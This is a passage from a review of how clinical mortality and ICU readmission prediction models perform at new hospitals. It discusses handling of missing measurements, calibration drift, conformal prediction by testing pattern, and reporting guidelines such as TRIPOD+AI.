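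The threshold for logistic regression is much lower than in the eICU experiment, where 2,400 local patients were not enough for the same type of model. The outside data probably explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues applied a model built on 23 American hospitals to another American hospital, while the Dresden patients were mixed with a larger group from one hospital with different recording habits. YAIB's fine-tuning trains on outside data first and local data afterwards, so the final adjustments to the model come from local patients.

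### Wrong risks for one group of patients

At three Dutch hospitals, a single correction at the new site would not be enough. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) predicted which of 44,837 patients who had left intensive care would return to the ICU or die within seven days. The outcome is mostly readmission, so the results bear on mortality only indirectly. They used XGBoost and filled missing values with medians, or with a fixed value where they judged a feature not to be missing at random. They left out counts of measurements.

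At Amsterdam University Medical Center, a model trained on the hospital's own patients had an AUROC of 0.765. Models from the other two hospitals, one of which is OLVG, scored 0.697 and 0.705, and a model pooled from both scored 0.711. The table compares the average predicted risk with the share of the medical center's patients who died.

| Amsterdam patients | Readmitted or died | Own model | OLVG model | Pooled model |
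|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cardiac surgery | 2.2% | 3.2% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| All others | 9.2% | 8.1% | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Everyone | 5.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The pooled model was almost exactly right for patients who had not had cardiac surgery but predicted three times the true risk for those who had. Scaling every prediction down by 27% would correct the overall average, but the cardiac surgery patients would still have a predicted risk of 5.0%, more than twice the true figure, and the others would drop to 6.8%, well below their true 9.2%. Recalibrating the two groups separately would fix both averages. Dam and colleagues deliberately left their models uncalibrated to see how far the predicted risks would drift.

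### Masked codes and decayed values

Two mortality studies used networks that handle gaps in other ways, but their external tests are weaker than they first appear.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained five networks on MIMIC-IV and tested them on MIMIC-III and eICU. The inputs were age, sex, diagnosis codes from the current and earlier ICU stays, and the time between stays, with no vital signs or laboratory results. A masking layer made the networks skip missing codes, so the codes did not have to be imputed, but this gives little evidence about how well masking handles missing measurements such as lactate.

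The best scores were 0.95 on MIMIC-IV, the training dataset, 0.858 on MIMIC-III and 0.802 on eICU. Only the eICU result counts as external validation, because MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV and covers some of the same years. The MIMIC-IV score also calls for caution, because hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes after a patient leaves. A model running on the first day of a stay would not have the code for a complication that occurred on the last.

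Yan and colleagues found that most calibration curves stayed near the diagonal on the two Boston databases but strayed from it on eICU, where 9.5% of patients died, compared with 19.1% in MIMIC-IV. They also trained on batches with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which should inflate predicted risks, as class weights do. At MIMIC-IV's death rate, such batches should multiply the predicted odds of death by about four.

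The Mayo Clinic's COVID-19 model is a rare large test of GRU-D outside the benchmark databases. In *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning*, Sankaranarayanan, Balan and colleagues (2021) used 54 variables measured within 72 hours of a patient's first positive test to predict death within 21 days of that test. Of the 11,807 patients, 95.4% survived and most were never in intensive care.

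In cross-validation, GRU-D had an AUROC of 0.938. The AUROC was 0.935 for a GRU with mask and time gap as extra inputs, 0.933 for forward fill, 0.932 for average fill and 0.934 for a combination of standard classifiers on forward-filled values. These differences are within the standard errors of 0.004 to 0.006.

The researchers then measured how much the pattern of testing contributed to the model's performance. They replaced every laboratory result with the outcome of a coin flip, so the laboratory data showed only which tests were done and when. The AUROC fell to 0.904. Removing the laboratory variables lowered it to 0.890. The pattern of testing therefore added 0.014 to the AUROC, more than any single variable, and the results themselves added another 0.034.

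The validation set was 2,372 patients who tested positive after the training period ended on 15 December 2020. GRU-D scored 0.901 on them. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 85% of the patients who died, and 14% of the patients it flagged died. This tests the model as the pandemic changed, but within the same health system. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could have held out one of the Mayo Clinic's campuses in Minnesota, Florida or Arizona, but they split the patients by date. They also ran only GRU-D on the later patients, so the study can't show whether its way of handling missing measurements held up better over time than forward fill.

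### Prediction sets for patients with and without a test

A hospital that imports a model may want a guarantee about its errors. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of possible outcomes in place of a single risk, built so that the set contains the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. For a mortality model it works as follows:

1. Take calibration patients whose outcomes are known and who played no part in training.
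2. Score each one by 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% scores 0.2 if she survived and 0.8 if she died.
3. Sort the scores and pick a threshold. With 99 patients and a 90% target, it is the 90th smallest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.3, a patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survives" and one with an 80% risk gets "dies". For a patient with a 50% risk, both outcomes score 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the set is empty. With a threshold of 0.6, that patient's set would contain both outcomes.

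The 90% coverage guarantee requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients, and it holds only on average across all patients. If two-thirds of patients have a lactate test and their prediction sets contain the true outcome 95% of the time, coverage for untested patients could be 80% and overall coverage would still be 90%.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, addressed this by setting separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement. They chose the measurement whose missing rate varied most between hospitals in a group that they then left out of the rest of the experiment. They predicted death in hospital, mainly for 106,488 eICU patients from 82 hospitals, using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. They repeated the test between six care units of the Boston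 hospital in MIMIC-IV.

The coverage gap in the table is how far coverage was from 90%, in percentage points, in whichever of the two groups was further off. The last column gives the change in that gap when the researchers computed it for each hospital separately and then averaged the results.

| Data and model | Gap with one threshold | Gap with separate thresholds | Change within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
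| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | −0.45 |
| eICU, XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | +0.23 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.04 |
| MIMIC-IV units, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | same as pooled |
| MIMIC-IV units, XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 | same as pooled |
| MIMIC-IV units, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | same as pooled |

Separate thresholds reduced the gap in all six rows, by a median of 1.9 points. But three rows cover units of one hospital, and in the three that cover new hospitals, the median reduction was 1.2 points.

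Most of that gain disappeared within individual hospitals. One cause is that errors at different hospitals can cancel when results are pooled. If the prediction sets for untested patients are right 80% of the time at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target, although each hospital is 10 points off. This cancellation explains most of the lost gain for logistic regression and the neural network. For XGBoost, the main cause was weighting, because a hospital with many untested patients can dominate the pooled figure for those patients. XGBoost's gain reversed within hospitals, but both the reversal and its pooled gain were small enough to be chance.

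The choice of groups affects coverage too. You et al. also split patients into three groups by predicted risk, then checked coverage for patients with and without each of 83 to 106 measurements. For XGBoost on eICU, the worst coverage gap was 2.0 points with the risk groups and 11.6 points with the groups based on one missing measurement. Some of this improvement came from the larger prediction sets that the risk groups gave.

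Neither approach works well for patients who die. Fewer than 11% of the eICU patients died, so a method can include the true outcome for 90% of patients while missing nearly every death. With XGBoost and separate thresholds, the prediction set included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Setting thresholds by risk and outcome together raised this to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then contained both outcomes, which gives a doctor no information.

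The study shows how to check a model by the pattern of testing, but it does not compare ways of handling missing measurements, because all three models received imputed values.

### Whether avoiding imputation helps a model travel

None of these studies isolates the effect of imputation on performance at new hospitals. The two that transferred networks between databases always used forward fill and masks. The Dresden and Dutch studies each used one method of filling gaps throughout. Yan and colleagues had no measurements to fill, and the Mayo Clinic study compared several ways of handling missing values but only within one health system. None of the transfer tests included SeFT, MissTSM or the convolutional model of Liu and colleagues.

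Mehdizavareh and colleagues designed a network for use at new hospitals. It first learns from 8,267 MIMIC-III admissions to generate artificial patients, including the values of 13 laboratory tests and when staff ordered them. The researchers then hide some of the artificial values and train a transformer to recover them. The trained transformer makes predictions for eICU patients in one pass, without further training.

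The model's typical error, scaled to the spread of each test, was 0.193 when filling gaps on MIMIC-III and 0.297 when forecasting on eICU. Because the task changed along with the hospitals, the increase does not show how much error the change of hospitals added. The model is in effect an imputer that can be used at other hospitals, and predicting deaths would still require feeding its estimates to a mortality model.

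Another candidate is a foundation model for health records, which researchers pretrain on a very large collection of records and then adapt to particular tasks. Many of these models treat a record as a sequence of coded events, which has no empty cells to fill, and pretraining on many hospitals might teach a model which practices are specific to one hospital. Mehdizavareh and colleagues point out that most of these models target coded events or general patient histories and need further training for each new task. That extra training makes comparisons harder to interpret, because better performance at a new hospital could come from the size of the pretraining data, the adaptation or the absence of imputation.

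A cleaner test would train three versions of the same network on MIMIC-IV, one with missing values filled in, one with them filled in and marked by masks, and one with them left out, and then score all three at each eICU hospital. It would also be worth repeating the test with several training samples and random seeds, because the results of the two database studies differ.

### What reporting guidelines ask about missing data

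Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, authors should describe how they handled missing data, give reasons for leaving any data out, and report how much data was missing in each setting. They should also explain what users should do when an input is unavailable or of poor quality. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging whether a prediction study is likely to be biased, assess whether the analysis handled patients with missing data appropriately.

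Dam and colleagues followed TRIPOD-AI, an earlier name for TRIPOD+AI, and stated how they filled in missing values for each kind of feature. Bohlen and colleagues published the missing rate of every variable at both hospitals, so readers can see that the oxygen field means different things in Dresden and Boston. They also clearly reported that they excluded patients with more than half the variables missing, but a hospital using the model would still need predictions for those patients.

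Unavailable inputs are a harder problem for a model that uses masks. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues dated each result to when staff collected the sample, although results can take much longer to arrive. If the live system treats a delayed result as missing, GRU-D receives the same mask as if nobody had ordered the test, and its prediction is biased. A laboratory backlog at a new hospital would then affect the prediction in the same way as a doctor's decision not to test.
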